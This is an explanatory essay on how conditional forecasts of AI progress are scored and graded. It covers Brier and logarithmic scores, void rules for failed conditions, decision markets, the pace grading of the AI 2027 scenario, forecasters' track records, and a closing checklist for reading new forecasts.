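| Length of autonomous work | Coding tasks that take people years, by March 2027 | The same until October 2027, then weaker models for about three months | Whole jobs by the mid-2030s | Increasing, but firms need decades to make full use of it |
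| Speed | AI speeds up algorithmic progress 50 times by September 2027 | Speed-up falls from 70 to 20 times, then reaches 200 times in February 2028 | Ten-year delay to superintelligence, with very fast economic growth | Rapid progress in models, slow change in organisations |
| Computing power | Leading company has 20% of the world's AI compute | Leading company's share rises to 50% | Enough for AI to do most paid work by the mid-2030s | Not one of the four stages |
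| Security | China steals a model in February 2027 | Same theft, then protection against the most capable states | Each country can verify that the other is complying | No theft assumed |
| Governance | Joint committee votes to continue | Joint committee votes to slow down; government merges the American projects | Verified deal between the United States and China | Workplaces, training and labour law adapt gradually |
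| Date | Expert-level remote work in autumn 2027; superintelligence in December 2027 | AI surpasses top experts in February 2028; superintelligence in April 2028 | Most jobs by the mid-2030s; superintelligence in 2040 | Reorganised work in a couple of decades |

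## How conditional forecasts are scored

If a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by some date, neither outcome proves the forecast right or wrong. If the forecast also assumed that nobody would slow AI development, and somebody did, it may not apply to what happened. Fair scoring therefore needs separate rules for handling probabilities and conditions.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

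The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey from around the start of 2025, in which 421 people forecast the coming year of AI progress. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. The median answer was 60% and OpenAI did raise the rating, so the median forecast scored (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

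The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so their logarithmic score is −ln(0.023) = 3.77. Subject experts, who gave 8.6%, score 2.45, and a 50% guess would have scored 0.69. The two groups' Brier scores are close, at 0.95 and 0.84. The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating people who thought something unlikely from people who thought it nearly impossible, and it gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast for something that then happens.

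Both scores are "proper", which means a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70% and reports it, she expects a Brier score of 0.21. If she reports 100% instead, she expects a worse score of 0.30.

### Scoring only the branch that happens

Organisers usually score a conditional forecast if its condition holds and declare it void if the condition fails. The invented forecaster from earlier sections gave a 60% chance of reaching a target by 2030 without a slowdown and 20% with one. Only one of those two forecasts can ever count:

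| What happens by 2030 | Brier score for her 60% | Brier score for her 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, target reached | 0.16 | Void |
| No slowdown, target not reached | 0.36 | Void |
| Slowdown, target reached | Void | 0.64 |
| Slowdown, target not reached | Void | 0.04 |

This rule is still proper as long as the forecaster can't influence whether the condition holds. Prediction markets apply it by refunding bets, which is a nuisance for them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives this as one reason they have been slow to offer conditional questions.

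Void forecasts also provide no evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose two people answer 50 unrelated conditional questions, each with a true chance of 60%. One always answers 60% and the other 40%. If all 50 questions count, the person answering 60% gets the better total score about 90% of the time. If each condition has only a one-in-ten chance of holding, about five questions count, and with five that person wins only 68% of the time. The problem is worse for AI forecasts because their conditions tend to fail together. For example, one international treaty could void every forecast that assumed no slowdown.

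A forecast that assumes no pause in AI development can be scored only if no pause happens. Pauses are more likely when AI is advancing fast, so these forecasts will mostly be scored when progress has been slow, and the scored forecasts won't be a representative sample.

A vague condition causes a different problem, because the forecaster can decide afterwards whether it held. Suppose she thinks each event she forecasts has a 60% chance of happening, and expects to explain away half of her misses as the result of a slowdown. Out of 100 such forecasts, about 60 hits and 20 misses will count, so she gets her best expected score by reporting 75% (60 ÷ 80). If she could explain away every miss, she would get it by reporting 100%. Even an honest forecaster can distort her record this way if she looks harder for a slowdown after a miss than after a hit.

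### Whether the 2026 halts broke the condition

The forecast published with *AI 2027* assumed that neither governments nor AI companies would slow development. OpenAI's two training halts and Anthropic's postponed pretraining may have violated that assumption.

On a strict reading, the condition failed in August 2026, because OpenAI chose to stop, the wording sets no minimum length for a halt, and a halt to repair security counts. The forecast would then be void for all later dates, so Lifland and Jurkovic couldn't take credit even if a superhuman coder arrived in 2027.

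On a looser reading, the condition is about the pace of the whole field. OpenAI's other research continued during the August pause, and METR found that Anthropic sped up in the same months. A pause of a few weeks is also very short compared with the forecast's 80% interval. The AI Futures Project seems to read the condition this way, since it was still comparing events with the scenario in November. Its new condition excludes only a "substantial" slowdown.

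The looser reading makes more sense for most purposes, except when a forecast narrowly misses. If a superhuman coder arrived in late January 2028, someone who had forecast it for 2027 could fairly blame Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. The group's August condition, development "as fast as is technically feasible", is harder to treat as met, because OpenAI announced its first pause that month.

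A numerical limit in the condition would have prevented the argument. For example, the condition could have been that none of the three leading companies halts frontier training for more than 60 days in total, with a named person to judge whether it was met.

### When a forecast helps choose the branch

The void rule stops being proper when officials act on the forecast, because the forecaster can then influence which branch gets scored. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term "decision markets" for markets that forecast what will happen if somebody makes a given decision. According to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Othman and Sandholm were the first to formally analyse what happens when a decision-maker relies on such forecasts.

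Suppose an official has two plans for preventing the theft of a model's weights and will adopt whichever one a forecaster rates higher. The forecaster privately gives Plan A a 50% chance of working and Plan B 20%. If she reports this, the official adopts Plan A, and she expects a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If she reports 10% for Plan A, the official adopts Plan B, and she expects a score of 0.16 from her honest 20% forecast for that plan. She expects a better score if she steers the official to the worse plan, because its failure is easier to predict. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) states the general result that no scoring rule guarantees honest reports if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

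Chen and colleagues showed that some randomness solves this problem. The official adopts the higher-rated plan nine times in ten and the other plan once in ten, and the forecaster's score is divided by the adopted plan's chance of being chosen. Her expected total is then the same as if the official were certain to try both plans. If she reports honestly, that total is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. If she reports 10% for Plan A, her expected score on that plan rises to 0.41 and her total to 0.57, which is worse, so lying no longer helps her.

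The remedy is only partial, because one time in ten the official has to adopt a plan that is 30 percentage points less likely to work. No government would decide by lottery whether to halt frontier AI, but it might accept a lottery for smaller choices, such as which data centres to inspect first.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking instead about a proxy, something that indicates how the options would turn out and that the official will see whichever option she picks. She can then always choose the one that looks best. The method depends on a good proxy, which is hard to find for a decision nobody has made before.

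All of this assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* calls that kind of assumption "patently false" in many real uses and designs rules for experts who want a particular decision. AI forecasts need such rules more than most forecasts do, because Lifland and colleagues want a pause and company leaders want investment.

### Tests before the target date

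Nobody can yet score a forecast of expert-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Researchers can still check these forecasts for errors in other ways.

The most direct way to score a conditional forecast is to check its intermediate estimates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast estimated spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress separately, so each can be compared with what happened. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander found that she came close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when they improved by 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold gains. Her 30% figure came mainly from one paper about an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easy improvements.

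This kind of check works only if forecasters publish intermediate predictions. A writer at Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, which he thought about 6% likely. But he complained that the company had defined its target loosely and made no intermediate predictions.

Readers can check forecasts for coherence without waiting for the outcomes. Besides the total-probability check described earlier, they can compare nested targets. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder, so its probability of arriving by a given date should be no higher than the Automated Coder's. Incoherent forecasts always get a worse Brier score than some coherent alternative, whatever happens. For example, someone who gives 60% to a target arriving by 2030 and 60% to its not arriving scores 0.52 on the pair, while 50% for each would score 0.50 (lower is better).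 But a perfectly coherent forecaster can still be wrong about everything.

In reciprocal scoring, each person predicts the median forecast of another skilled group and is scored as soon as that median is known. This encourages effort on questions that won't resolve for decades, but it can't detect an error that everybody shares. For example, anyone who predicted in 2022 that superforecasters would give 2.3% to the mathematics gold medal would have had a perfect reciprocal score. Reports of such questions also need care. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of panellists' predictions about each other.

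Researchers can also test a method on past data to see whether it would have predicted what came next. But knowledge of what happened later can leak into the test through the choice of data or, for AI forecasters, through their training text. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust papers that use questions with known answers to claim that AI matches superforecasters.

Past data are also of limited use for scoring conditional forecasts because they show only what happened, not what would have happened under a different condition. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is getting around this with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to compare the outcomes of both choices. About a year ago, the institute found that AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions than on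 ordinary ones.

### Grading the pace of *AI 2027*

Forecasters can grade a detailed scenario while it is still unfolding because the detail provides specific hypotheses, as Lifland put it in the podcast interview *50* (AXRP, 2026).

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In the simplest version,

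pace = progress made ÷ progress predicted for the same period

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so progress was about 0.2 times as fast as predicted.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
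| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
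| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last row comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The AI Futures Project considers its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen to measure that concern showed no increase.

The overall grade has gone up twice:

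| Graded | Overall pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% | Average of categories |
| July 2026 | About 75% | Preliminary, with newer data |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | Older predictions dropped; range depends on the metrics and the averaging |

The rise doesn't show that AI sped up by the same amount, because the group removed its mid-2025 benchmark predictions in August, including the SWE-bench one it had missed. The score also depends on how the group averages its predictions. In February, a plain average of all 15 would have given 75%, but seven were about compute, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want compute to dominate. That was reasonable, since they are much less sure about what AI can do with a given amount of compute than about how much compute there will be.

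Results also depend on the starting point. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.3x to 1.9x, and later evidence suggests that it actually rose from 1.1x to 1.4x. Uplift has covered a sixth of the predicted distance if measured from the scenario's starting point, but half if measured from its actual starting point. Something like this explains the very low figure for uplift, 17%, that Second Thoughts reported. One of the graders replied there that the figure described the pace of progress, not the level of uplift, and was so low mostly because the group had changed its mind about the level. AI Futures Project forecasters explain that they made their original estimate before METR's first trial came out.

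To turn a pace into a date, divide the time between the scenario's publication and the event by the pace:

| Pace since April 2025 | Takeoff begins (January 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (December 2027 in the scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |

"Takeoff" here means the rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence. The 65% row matches what Lifland and Kokotajlo published. They then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method assumes that the ratio stays constant, but there is little reason to expect this if AI starts to speed up its own development.

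In November, Lifland and colleagues found AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. This is consistent with the August grade, which measures how far AI had come since April 2025. Total progress since then can be behind the scenario even if AI is now speeding up progress more than the scenario projected. If the November finding is right, the next few grades should rise without any change of metrics.

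The lead could also disappear. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, which would mean that AI accounts for less of it. Naam also calculates that the scenario overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Part of that gap arises because Kokotajlo and colleagues were forecasting performance on tasks like METR's, and had warned that real work might differ.

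The scenario writers assigned all the pace grades themselves. The praise for Kokotajlo's 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like" also comes from one of them, Alexander, who later became Kokotajlo's co-author and reviews the post in *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander also lists errors in the post. American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, well before Kokotajlo predicted, and the AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

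### Forecasters' track records

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though the forecasts were biased in some important areas. Forecasters seem to do less well on questions about AI.

The best-documented record is from the 2022 tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 that had resolved. Four of them concerned AI:

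| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold standard | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all of them. If they had been, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting researchers count the underestimates as one mistake because of this shared cause, and expect no repeat. Others suspect that the superforecasters' usual method, starting from how often similar things have happened before, works badly for AI.

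The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. So the AI errors don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a formula that continued the current trend.

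In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% a year before then. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

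That last verdict is generous, since a prediction that takes 18 months to come true instead of six is off by a factor of three. The same allowance would turn a two-year forecast into a six-year one. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, grades "the loudest public predictions" and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true. The four misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five famous predictions are no fairer a sample than Todd's, which leans towards mathematics, coding and revenue, where AI has advanced fastest. Todd accepts that forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic output have been right so far.

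When a forecast is loosely worded, its score also depends on who grades it. The Ledger counts the prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce in 2025" as a miss. But Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a grade of fairly accurate to their own scenario's statement that AIs of 2025 "function more like employees".

Even exact numbers can mislead. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, three of which earlier models had already solved between them.

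### From benchmarks to dates for expert work

The 2025 survey shows how well informed people can do over one year:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
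| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were much more accurate about benchmarks than about money or public opinion. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, but those who expected it later predicted 2025 about equally well, so the benchmark results give little reason to trust the 2030 date more. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about expert-level AI, because they disagree about how much the scores mean. For instance, RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines.

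Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had no measurable connection with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A good short-term record is therefore a reason to trust someone's next short-term forecast, but it is weak evidence that they are right about a date that depends on whether AI's skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest of expert work. Accuracy in forecasting harder-to-measure things, such as how much of a law firm's work AI does without correction, would be better evidence.

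### A checklist for reading a new forecast

1. Write down the target and its test. If it contains a word like "most", look for a number. Check whether it requires AI to be in use or only to exist.
2. Write the condition next to the date. If there isn't one, ask whether the forecaster would call the forecast void or wrong after a treaty, a war or a chip shortage.
3. Find out how long a halt would break the condition, and who decides.
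4. Look for at least three points on the curve. A single year could be a median, a most likely year or the setting of a story.
5. Look for the forecast if the condition fails, and for the chance of that. If both are there, check that they add up to the overall figure.
6. Change the least certain input by a plausible amount. If the date moves by ten years, the forecast is mostly a guess about that input.
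7. Find something the forecaster expects within a year that people with later dates don't. Save it before the year is over.
8. When somebody cites a track record, ask who chose the questions, who graded them and how many could have gone differently from the rest.
9. Consider what the forecaster wants you to do. If it is to slow AI down, success would void the forecast.
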